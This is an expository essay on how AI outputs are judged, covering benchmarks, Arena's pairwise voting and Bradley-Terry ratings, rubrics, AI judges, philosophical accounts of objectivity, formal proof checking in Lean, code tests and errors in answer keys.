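# Judging the quality of AI outputs: what can be measured objectively, and how culture and personal bias affect human evaluation

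## How the outputs of AI systems are judged

An AI system's output is whatever it produces in response to a request, such as a text, a program, a proof, an image or a completed task. Judging an output means scoring it or saying whether it is better than another. The judges include paid raters, subject experts, users who vote on public websites and, increasingly, other AI systems. Developers use these judgments to train their systems and decide which versions to release, and buyers use them to choose a product.

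How much to trust such a score depends on the quality it measures. A programmer can check whether a program sorts a list correctly by running it. There is no comparable test for whether a poem is moving, and two careful readers may disagree about that without either having misread the poem. Most outputs, even simple ones, raise both kinds of question.

### One request and what can be asked of the answer

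Suppose a user asks two AI systems for a condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. The note must be under 120 words and mention the memorial on 12 June at 3 pm. Note A is 110 words long, dwells on how much a father leaves behind, and ends with a promise to pray for the family. Note B is 45 words long, expresses sorrow, offers help at work, and says the sender will come to the memorial. Both give the date and time.

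A program can count the words in each note and search it for the date, and anyone who accepts the request as written has no grounds to dispute the result. Clarity and completeness are only partly checkable. One could ask ten readers of the notes when the memorial takes place and count the right answers, but a reader may answer correctly and still find the note clumsy. Both notes contain everything the user listed, but an evaluator (a person who judges outputs) who thinks a condolence note should offer help will find note A incomplete. The request gives no basis for deciding whether that evaluator is right.

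People are more likely to disagree about warmth, tact and religious tone. The promise of prayer may comfort a devout family but bother a secular one, and the user didn't mention the family's faith. Note B's brevity may seem considerate or cold.

### Ways of judging

A criterion is the stated respect in which someone judges an output, such as accuracy, clarity or helpfulness. A program can apply a criterion that comes down to a rule, such as whether a text has fewer than 120 words. Developers test code in this way, by running it on inputs for which they know the right result. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Chatbot Arena*, their paper on the voting website of that name, that most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, rely on predefined answers or test cases because such tests are cheap and repeatable. They also list problems with these benchmarks. Fixed questions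 leak into the data on which developers train new systems, and for many complex tasks, such as writing a condolence note, a definitive right answer is hard or even impossible to establish.

Sometimes an evaluator judges an output by comparing it with a reference answer, a good answer that a person wrote beforehand. The method is common in machine translation. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which the evaluator sees an English sentence, a German reference translation and the system's German translation, and scores the system's translation from 0 to 100. This works fairly well for translation, where good answers tend to resemble each other. Good condolence notes might have hardly a sentence in common, so closeness to a reference would be a poor guide to their quality.

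People can rate an output on a scale without a reference to compare it with. In another task that Bavaresco and colleagues reproduce, people rate how plausible it is that a reply belongs to a conversation, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). For the note, the scale might run from "cold" to "warm". But two people with the same impression of the note may give it different ratings, such as 3 and 4.

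In a pairwise comparison, evaluators only say which of two outputs is better, so they don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. Chiang and colleagues chose this method because they found it hard to set one consistent grading standard for so many users. But the choice alone doesn't show whether the preferred output was slightly or far better, or whether either was fit to use. Some designs capture more of this detail. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, gives evaluators five options, from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, and lets them mark both as bad or skip the pair. In its documentation, NVIDIA recommends human comparison when there is no known right answer and automatic scoring when there is one.

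A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points for each. A rubric for the condolence note might give two points for staying under 120 words, two for the correct date and time, three for mentioning the loss before the arrangements, and three for not presuming the family's religion. Evaluators who use a rubric have less to decide for themselves, but the person who wrote it has already made some judgments for them. In this case, that person decided that the note should not presume the family's religion and that this matters more than getting the date right.

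Finally, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can judge outputs in place of a person. Such an AI judge can rate on a scale, choose between two outputs or work through a rubric. Setting one up takes little effort. Bavaresco and colleagues mostly gave their models the instructions written for human evaluators, and added that the model should reply with one of the permitted answers and no explanation. The models' agreement with people varied greatly from task to task.

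In practice, developers combine these methods. For example, a developer could have a program count the words, an AI judge apply the rubric, and people choose between the notes that pass both checks.

### What the scores are for

Developers use people's judgements of outputs to train the systems that produced them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the original system so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the system directly on the compared pairs. If most evaluators prefer note A, training will push the system towards promising prayer in general, including in notes to families who would not want it.

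So it matters who the evaluators are. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) point out in *compar:IA* that both training methods need data on human preferences, which is scarce and mostly not public for many languages other than English. Their project is a French government website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed systems. It had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89% of its data is in French.

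Developers also consult evaluators before a release by placing models under codenames on Arena, a public voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Google's image generator Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, appeared there as "Nano-Banana". Arena's *FAQ* tells voters that their feedback can influence "which models move forward", and in 2025 LMArena wrote that users' preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. The company benefits from stressing its own influence, but developers regularly test models there before launch, which supports its claim.

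People outside the laboratories mostly see the scores in leaderboards, which are public rankings of systems. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) describes the buyer's question as which system they would be comfortable putting in front of customers, employees or citizens. Arena (2026) lists prices next to its scores, and in November 2026 it recommended one model for "near-frontier performance at 1/10th the price". Judging AI outputs is now a large business. Arena sells evaluations to companies and to AI developers, some of whose models it ranks. Its chief executive told The Next Web (2026) that it competes "for the same dollar" as firms such as Mercor and Scale AI, which supply human judgements for training. Mercor's annualized revenue passed one billion dollars in 2026.

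The same votes can serve several of these purposes at once. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained image generators on five million of its users' pairwise votes, combined with rubric scores, and that one of the generators rose to second place on its image leaderboard. This is good evidence that the model's images had become more appealing to Arena's voters, but not that they had improved by any other standard.

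### How Arena works

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site in May 2023, presented it as a tournament with ratings borrowed from chess. A user types any request, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The user can continue chatting with both before voting for one, or choosing "tie" or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote, and votes from people who already know them do not count towards the ranking. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker.

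The site picks new models for pairs more often so that their ratings stabilize sooner, and highly ranked models more often because visitors want to try them.

By January 2024 Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. On 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. In June 2026, Anastasios Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months* reported more than 82 million votes, over 700 million conversations and over 10 million monthly visitors across the whole platform. Arena has also added AutoEval, which uses a reward model to rank a new system within hours rather than days, without waiting for votes.

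One strength of this procedure is that the person who requested the condolence note is also the voter. They may well know whether the bereaved family is religious, which no hired rater could. But they vote without a stated criterion. Someone who picks note A may have liked its warmth, its length or its prayer, and nobody can tell which from the vote. Another limit is that the colleague who would receive the note doesn't vote.

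### From votes to ratings

Arena turns its votes into one number per system with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each system has a rating, and the probability that a voter prefers A's answer to B's depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is A's rating minus B's.

With a gap of 100 points, d/400 is 0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so A has a 64% chance of winning. The chance is 50% with equal ratings, 76% with a gap of 200 points, and 91% with a gap of 400.

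The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions from chess, where the Elo rating system uses the same curve. Chiang and colleagues write the model with the constant e instead of 10 and without the 400; multiplying their values by about 174 converts them to the Elo scale. The code in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) also sets a starting rating of 1,000, which is equally arbitrary because adding the same amount to every rating changes no prediction. A rating of 1,500 therefore has meaning only in relation to other ratings. Voters who find both notes bad cannot lower both systems' ratings relative to the other systems, because each vote only compares the two.

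A program searches for the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. If there are only two systems and A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the best-fitting gap is 100 points. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so 54 wins, 20 ties and 26 losses give the same gap. With more systems, the model can also estimate the gap between two that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200, and the model predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C. This assumes that all the systems can be placed on a single scale of strength.

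At first Arena used the standard chess method, which adjusts ratings after every game. If a system with a 64% chance of winning wins, its rating rises by a fixed constant times 0.36, the difference between the result (1) and the prediction (0.64). This method gives recent games more weight than old ones, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. Most AI models don't change after release, and Arena has the complete record of votes, so in December 2023 it switched to calculating the ratings from all the votes at once, which made them noticeably more stable.

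With the formula, a buyer can estimate from a leaderboard's ratings how often people would prefer a cheaper system's answer, which the rank order alone does not show. On 22 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. A 7-point gap means that voters would choose the leader about 51% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena lists at a hundredth of the price, had 1,436 points. Even with a gap of 91 points, it would win about 37 votes in 100 against the leader. Arena also corrects its ratings for style, so the raw vote shares may differ somewhat.

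Arena publishes a margin of error with each rating, along with the range of ranks that the margins allow. The margins shrink as votes come in. They measure only the random variation in which votes were collected, so they would be just as narrow if every voter were biased toward long answers.

Millions of votes can thus show quite precisely how often Arena's users prefer one system to another without showing how good the answers are. Which qualities of an output can be measured in a way that doesn't depend on who measures them? How do evaluators' habits, expectations and cultures affect the scores? And since AI judges can now score outputs far faster than people can read them, which judgements should people still make themselves?

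## What "objective" can mean

A company that calls its scores objective is asking buyers to trust them. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, finds this appeal in every use of the word. The speaker means, roughly, "I endorse this and you should too." The grounds for the trust vary, though. Douglas distinguishes eight and argues that none of them reduces to another. Four meanings of "objective" matter most for judging AI outputs, and the last three below come from Douglas's list:

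- *Attitude-independence*: a matter is objective if the answer does not depend on anyone's attitudes, that is, on what anyone believes, wants or likes.
- *Procedural objectivity*: a procedure is objective if it leaves no room for personal discretion, so that everyone who follows it correctly gets the same result.
- *Concordant objectivity*: a judgement is objective if competent judges converge on it.
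- *Interactive objectivity*: a community's judgements are objective if they survive open criticism from people with differing standpoints.

Attitude-independence is a property of the thing people are judging. The other three describe how people reach a judgement, and they come in degrees.

### Answers that do not depend on attitudes

Whether a sorting program returns a list in order doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Douglas leaves independence from all human thought off her list because nobody can check for it directly. People can only collect signs of it, and she describes two. One is that separate routes lead to the same result, as when a birdwatcher identifies a bird by its colours and again by its song. The other is that people can use the result as a tool, as physicists use electrons to make images of other things. A sorting program that passes its tests, has a proof of correctness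 and works inside a hundred other programs shows both signs. But the routes have to be separate. If the tests and the proof rest on the same misreading of the request, their agreement is little evidence that the program does what was asked.

The phrase "anyone's attitudes" needs some care, because an answer can depend on readers' attitudes without depending on the judge's. For example, the answer to which of two summaries most Brazilian readers prefer would change if their tastes changed, but a researcher in Oslo who dislikes both summaries can still be wrong about it. For most questions about the quality of outputs, this weaker independence is the kind to hope for, since people write notes, summaries and explanations for readers, who have attitudes about them.

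### Rules that leave no discretion

The wish to remove judgement from science is more recent than science itself. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces its history through scientific atlases, the illustrated books that taught anatomists and botanists what a normal liver or a typical plant looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers took pride in using their judgement to choose typical or ideal specimens, and considered this choice the essence of their work. In the later nineteenth century, their successors came to see the same choice as a temptation. They turned to photographs and self-recording instruments and published the images "warts and all". Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity.

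The earlier atlas makers cared just as much about accuracy, so accuracy and mechanical objectivity are different aims, and they can conflict. A photograph of one unusual liver involves less interpretation than a drawing of a typical one, but a student may learn less from it. Daston and Galison argue that each kind of objectivity opposes a particular kind of subjectivity. Mechanical objectivity was a defence against interpretation and pet theories, so we shouldn't expect it to protect against a badly chosen rule.

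Counting the words in a condolence note leaves no room for discretion, but the count is little evidence of whether the note would console a grieving colleague. Douglas's own example is the multiple-choice test. Every grader using the same answer key arrives at the same score, but writing the key requires judgement. Setting a threshold also requires judgement. Whoever chooses a limit of 120 words decides that brevity matters enough to fail a beautiful note of 121.

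The historian Theodore Porter, who studied actuaries and state engineers, argues that officials adopt numerical rules when they are too weak to defend their experts' judgement in public, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*. AI developers who want outsiders to believe their results probably have a similar reason to like tests with fixed answers, besides their low cost.

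A rule can also take people's attitudes as its input. Arena leaves no room for discretion when it calculates ratings, but the votes it uses record what visitors liked.

### Agreement and criticism

One tests a judgement for concordant objectivity by asking people separately and checking whether their answers match. Douglas points out that agreement means more when the judges had little guidance. If ten evaluators with no instructions all have trouble with the same sentence, the sentence is probably at fault, whereas agreement among evaluators following a rubric that gives points for mentioning prayer may only reflect the rubric.

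But suppose all ten grew up in devout homes and find a condolence without a prayer cold. They all independently choose note A. Their shared upbringing explains this result at least as well as the note's quality does. Douglas warns of such "group illusion" and adds that someone also has to decide who counts as competent. Strict requirements for competence tend to produce panelists with similar training, who are likely to miss the same things.

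Disagreement among evaluators does little to show that a question has no objective answer. Five security engineers may disagree about whether a long program contains a flaw that an attacker could use, and there may be no rule that would settle it, but the program either has the flaw or doesn't.

The philosopher Helen Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, asks for more than matching answers. Her starting point is that evidence never picks out a theory unaided. People connect the two with background assumptions, and an assumption that everybody shares is hard to notice. So a community needs critics who don't share it, and it needs to treat them in a certain way. Longino sets four conditions:

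1. There are publicly recognized forums for criticizing evidence, methods and assumptions.
2. The community's beliefs change over time in response to the criticism, which Longino calls uptake. Merely tolerating dissent is not enough.
3. There are public standards that critics can appeal to, and these standards are themselves open to criticism.
4. Intellectual authority is equal, in the sense that consensus doesn't come from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters. This doesn't give everyone the same say on every matter regardless of training.

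Interaction alone would not be enough for objectivity, because one forceful person could spread a private view to the others. Under Longino's conditions, a secular member of the panel could ask why a prayer should count as warmth, and the others would have to give a reason or change the criterion. Arena's voters do not question each other this way, so a habit they share could affect millions of votes unchallenged.

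Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that differing standpoints help with complex tasks that have right answers, as well as with questions of taste or politics, because people with different experience notice different evidence. When developers settle disagreements by majority vote, they may discard the answers of the people who know most. The paper's examples include systems that too often label posts in African American English as toxic. Fazelpour and Fleisher also caution that belonging to a group doesn't guarantee the relevant insight, so a panel with one member from each group may still lack it.

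Criticism is too slow to use on every pair of condolence notes. It is more practical to debate the criteria, which evaluators then apply thousands of times.

### What anyone in a given position would judge

People sometimes disagree because they are in different positions, and each correctly reports what can be seen from there. In *Objectivity and Position*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1992) calls an observation *positionally objective* if anyone in the same position would make it. His example is the moon, which looks small to anyone observing it from the earth, and its real size doesn't contradict that observation. A position can include much more than a location, for instance what a person knows. Sen calls an observation subjective if someone invented it without looking, or if others in the same position can't reproduce it.

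Sen's example from public health is closer to rating AI outputs. At the time of his lecture, life expectancy in the Indian state of Kerala was over 70, compared with 57 in India as a whole, yet Kerala had by far the country's highest rate of self-reported illness. In Bihar, where death rates were extremely high, people reported very little illness. Americans reported more than Keralans. Judged by these reports, the United States would be the least healthy of the three and Bihar the healthiest. Sen's explanation is that education and regular visits to the doctor make people healthier and also better at noticing what is wrong with them. Comparing health across positions therefore requires combining the reports with other evidence, such as death rates, and Sen calls the result *trans-positional*.

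Ratings of AI answers could go wrong in the same way. Readers who know little medicine may find fewer faults in a medical answer than doctors would, so a system with poorly informed users might get higher ratings than an equally good system whose users are experts.

A position must be one that different people can occupy, such as "a reader in Brazil" rather than "a person with exactly this evaluator's tastes". If it includes too much detail about one person, every judgement becomes positionally objective and the concept is no longer useful. Sen imagines a terrified man who mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun. If the position includes his terror and everything else about his state of mind, anyone in it would see a gun, so the mistake counts as positionally objective.

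Even then, a common view isn't necessarily positionally objective. Sen considers societies that reserve certain skilled jobs for men, where many people believe that women lack the skills. Living there doesn't make the belief positionally objective, because a person can live there and think otherwise. Similarly, if 70% of Brazilian readers prefer one summary, it is an objective fact that most of them prefer it, but that doesn't make it the better summary "from Brazil", because the other 30% are in Brazil too.

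### The argument that quality cannot be objective

Many people would say that all this misses the point, because "good" is simply not a word for facts. Their reasoning might go as follows:

- **P1.** To call an output good is to evaluate it.
- **P2.** Evaluations express attitudes, such as approval or dislike.
- **P3.** What expresses an attitude has no attitude-independent answer.
- **Conclusion.** Whether an output is good has no attitude-independent answer.

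Even if this argument works, evaluators could still be objective in the sense of following a rule, agreeing with each other or defending their judgements against critics. Douglas thinks values themselves can be objective in the concordant and interactive senses, although she admits the idea sounds dissonant.

The word "express" is also a problem, because a remark can express an attitude and report a fact at the same time. A programmer who groans that the program crashes on empty lists is doing both. So P3 is plausible only for remarks that do nothing but express an attitude. For the argument to be valid, P2 must then mean that evaluations only express attitudes, which is a much stronger claim than that people usually have feelings about what they evaluate.

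P1 holds for the word "good" on its own, but it is less clear that it holds for much of what evaluators say. "The note leaves out the date" is a description, though it counts against the note, and thick concepts such as "clear" describe and evaluate at once.

Ordinary tools pose a problem for P2. In *Metaethics from a First Person Standpoint*, the philosopher Catherine Wilson (2016) tries to imagine a world in which "good" only marks how people react to things, and finds it hard to keep in mind. She catches herself thinking that a knife is terrible because it mashes the tomato. Her irritation is an attitude, but the knife really is bad for slicing tomatoes, and someone with no interest in tomatoes could agree. Likewise, a fraud investigator can judge one scam email better than another at fooling its victims while wishing that neither existed.

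Even the philosopher J. L. Mackie, whose *Ethics* (1977) opens with the claim that there are no objective values, accepted judgements of this kind. He allowed that value statements can be true or false when they apply an agreed standard, so the judges at a sheepdog trial can give the prize to the wrong dog.

A defender of P2 may answer that "good for slicing tomatoes" is not a real evaluation, because it only describes what the knife does, and evaluation begins when someone cares about sliced tomatoes. That may be right, but then calling an output good for its purpose isn't an evaluation either, and P1 is false for such judgements. The argument therefore fails for these judgements whether or not they count as evaluations.

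Realists reject P3, holding that an evaluation can express an attitude and also state a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone feels. An essay on moral facts in Boston Review argues that pointless suffering would not become good if Zeus started loving it. Some realists add that moral facts are really natural facts. An aesthetic realist would similarly say that a dull poem would stay dull even if everyone learned to admire it.

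Mackie disagreed. According to John Mizzoni's *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, Mackie granted that ordinary moral judgements presuppose objective values but thought these values a myth. The philosopher R. M. Hare had doubted that the dispute was about anything, since people might care about the same things whether or not objective values existed. Mackie replied that only a world with objective values would contain something that "backs up and validates" people's concern. Realists have to say what this something is. Their case is strong for pointless suffering, because hardly anyone can believe that its badness is a matter of taste. It is much harder to believe that a fact independent of every reader makes a 45-word condolence note considerate or cold.

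Realism is therefore a serious reason to doubt P3, but it gives an evaluator little help. Even if there were such a fact about the note, people would still have to look for it with the rules, agreement and criticism they already use. The objection to P2 is more practical, because evaluators can often test whether an output serves a purpose.

### Fixing the purpose and the audience

"Note A is good" is too vague to investigate until someone says what the note is for and who will read it. Suppose the sender wants to comfort the family, who are devout. A researcher could show both notes to devout people who have recently lost a parent and ask which one would have comforted them more. A secular evaluator who finds prayers off-putting might guess the result wrongly. The result may well be the opposite for a secular family, but the two findings would not conflict, because they are about different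 readers.

An answer can be relative to a purpose and an audience and still be objective, since objective measurements are relative to something too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a day in Durham, in the north of England, that seems "really hot" to a local and "very cold" to a Mexican visitor. Both will accept that it was 21°C. That figure depends on a scale that people invented and on assumptions about how thermometers work, but not on who reads the thermometer.

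Some purposes specify more fully than others what counts as a good output. "Sort these numbers in ascending order" leaves almost nothing open. "Comfort the family" leaves open whether the comfort should come on first reading or a month later, and how far a kind thought makes up for a clumsy sentence. Evaluators will fill these gaps with their own preferences unless someone fills them beforehand. But a purpose, like one of Sen's positions, can be specified too narrowly. If the purpose is to please one particular evaluator, that evaluator's sincere verdict can hardly be wrong.

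Choosing the purpose and the audience remains a value judgement. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, make this point about AI benchmarks by comparing them with intelligence tests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first such test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties, and practical uses like this have helped shape what counts as intelligence. Some later researchers hoped to avoid such judgements by defining intelligence statistically, as the factor that accounts for people's tendency to perform similarly across many mental tasks. But they still had to choose the tasks, and researchers have long worried that a different set might yield a different factor. Benchmark designers also decide which tasks matter enough to include, so the total score reflects what they cared about even when a program marks the answers without any discretion.

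This doesn't make the choice arbitrary or free people to believe what they like afterwards. Douglas argues that values may properly influence which questions people pursue and which errors they most want to avoid, but must not take the place of evidence. The sender may decide that offending a secular family would be worse than disappointing a devout one, but can't then treat the hope that note A will cause no offence as a reason to think it won't.

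The two roles can be hard to keep apart in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scientist who fears one kind of error and therefore picks a statistical model that is likely to favour the opposite result. It can be unclear whether this is caution or a way of fixing the conclusion in advance. The same doubt arises when an evaluator who worries about offence writes a rubric that nearly every religious note will fail. Longino's conditions help here because they apply to the choice of criteria as well as to the verdicts. A hospital might score AI-written discharge letters for brevity because its doctors are busy, but it should expect to hear from patients who couldn't follow the letters and be prepared to change the criterion.

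## Qualities that can be checked against a fact

Once someone has decided what an output is for, some requirements can be checked without relying on an evaluator's taste. The clearest example is the condolence note's word limit, although someone still has to decide how to count words. A program that splits the note at its spaces counts "3 pm" as two words and "3pm" as one. A note that repeats "sorry" 119 times would meet the limit, because the count measures only length.

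### Claims and records

An evaluator checks a factual claim by comparing it with a record. For when the memorial takes place, the record is the user's request. If the user mistyped the date and the memorial is really on 13 June, both notes give the wrong date even though they match the request.

Records also go out of date. In July 2026 a mathematician refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes asking the AI model Claude a couple of days later whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem remained open. That answer would have been correct a week earlier, and an evaluator using a reference book from June would still have marked it correct.

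### A counterexample anyone can check

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. Where it isn't zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one, so no two points land on the same spot, however far apart they are.

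The counterexample is a map of three variables that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced after work with the company's model Claude Fable. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With *u* short for 1 + *xy*, it turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
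- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Two calculations are enough to check the claim. The first shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The second shows that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, *xy* is −3/2, so *u* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the result is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0.

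Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification", but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. A constant determinant requires 1,329 coefficients to be zero, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The check does not depend on how someone found the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

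The calculation doesn't explain why the map works. Mathematicians later gave a geometric explanation, but Tao still doesn't find one step of it completely satisfying. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

### Proofs checked line by line

One counterexample can refute a general statement, but showing that a statement holds in infinitely many cases takes a proof. The longer the proof, the more chances a human reader has to miss a mistake. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write both a statement and its proof. It breaks the proof into very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. The kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so people can check a proof without trusting its author or understanding the argument.

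On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the next day that it was correct. As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out, their checks answer four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers:

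1. Does the formal statement express the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it? The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools found that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
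4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The last question matters because a proof checker can have bugs. Two months earlier, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had described a bug, since patched, that let Lean accept a bogus proof only a few lines long. A bogus proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass several separately written programs.

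Only people can judge whether a formal statement says what the user intended. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) notes that Lean can confirm only that the statement is well formed, not that it has the intended meaning. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so Lean will accept the proof. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Such mistakes are common even in the problem sets that researchers use for testing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems, reports 4,833 possible defects. For 398 of them, a program could certify the fault, for example by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem.

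A proof checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. Lean would accept a proof that 1,000,003 is odd, for example. The checker also gives mathematicians little help in understanding the result. According to Torres, Alpöge explained that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

### Programs and their tests

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, so developers test them. A test for a sorting program might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. Passing shows only that the program sorts this list correctly. If none of the tests contains a repeated number, a program that deletes duplicates but otherwise sorts correctly will pass them all.

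Tests can be wrong in two ways. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, call it a false positive when incomplete tests accept a wrong solution. A false negative occurs when tests reject a correct solution, for instance because they require an exact error message that wasn't in the request.

AI coding agents, which change software on their own, now often write the tests too. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes that five such agents made to test files. In 80.2% of them, the tests had weak explicit checks or none, so the code might run without anything comparing its result with the right one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes meant to make software faster. For most of the fixes that projects adopted, the new tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not show whether the fix had worked. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company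 Cognition, guards against this by running an agent's tests on the unrepaired program and requiring them to fail.

Scores built from checks like these can mislead if the check covers only part of what matters, the answer key is wrong, or the tasks do not resemble the work people want done. Adding more tasks of the same kind makes the score more precise but does not fix any of these problems.

### Incomplete checks: passing code and acceptable code

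METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has twice studied whether code that passes its tests is also good enough for a software project to accept. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR had the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its attempts, the model's code passed the tests that human developers had written for their own solutions, which the model could not see. METR reviewed 15 of the model's submissions by hand and found that none could be adopted without changes.

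Four of the 15 submissions passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and one had an error in its core function that the developers' tests did not detect. The passing code was still useful, because METR estimated that such submissions needed 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original developers had spent 1.3 hours on a typical issue. Four is a tiny sample, and METR made these judgements itself instead of asking the projects' developers.

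The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), fixed both weaknesses. Four maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them.

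METR therefore treats 68% as the best result that a patch writer could expect, and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The correction assumes that maintainers mistakenly reject good AI patches about as often as good human ones, which is plausible because they didn't know which were which. But the models had only one attempt and got no feedback, and the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The figure of one half may not hold for newer models or for models that can revise their work, but tests will probably still miss a good deal.

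The maintainers objected to some patches for not solving the problem or for breaking other code, errors that better tests would have caught. They objected to others only for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions.

Some qualities of code that seem to be matters of taste can be checked against a fact, but nobody has written the test. One FrontierCode task is to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the screen. Users see the same text either way, but the patch fails the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A tester could check for this problem by redirecting the function's output to a file and seeing whether the whole warning arrives there.

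### Wrong answer keys

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, asking for problems whose answers were easy to verify and hard to guess. Many adapt a known calculation to a new case, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Because physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, the organizers asked for numerical answers. One problem originally asked for the rate at which a hypothetical particle turns into light inside a solid. The final version gives values for the particle and the material and asks for two numbers.

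Five AI agents attempted each problem once with web search and once without. The best, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of 50 right with web search, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Its score was initially lower because its answers to several other problems disagreed with the key. The organizers consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra's answer proved right in every one of these cases. The organizers also found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, and changed the grading to allow for the different choices the agents had made.

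An answer key thus records what somebody concluded, and experts can be wrong about their own specialty. In this case, differences between a model's answers and the key exposed the errors. An error that appeared in both would probably have gone unnoticed.

Even a few errors in an answer key distort comparisons between strong systems. If 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a system that makes no mistakes scores 95, and one that repeats the key's errors can score higher. As systems improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes are actually errors in the key, and people find it harder to tell which ones are.

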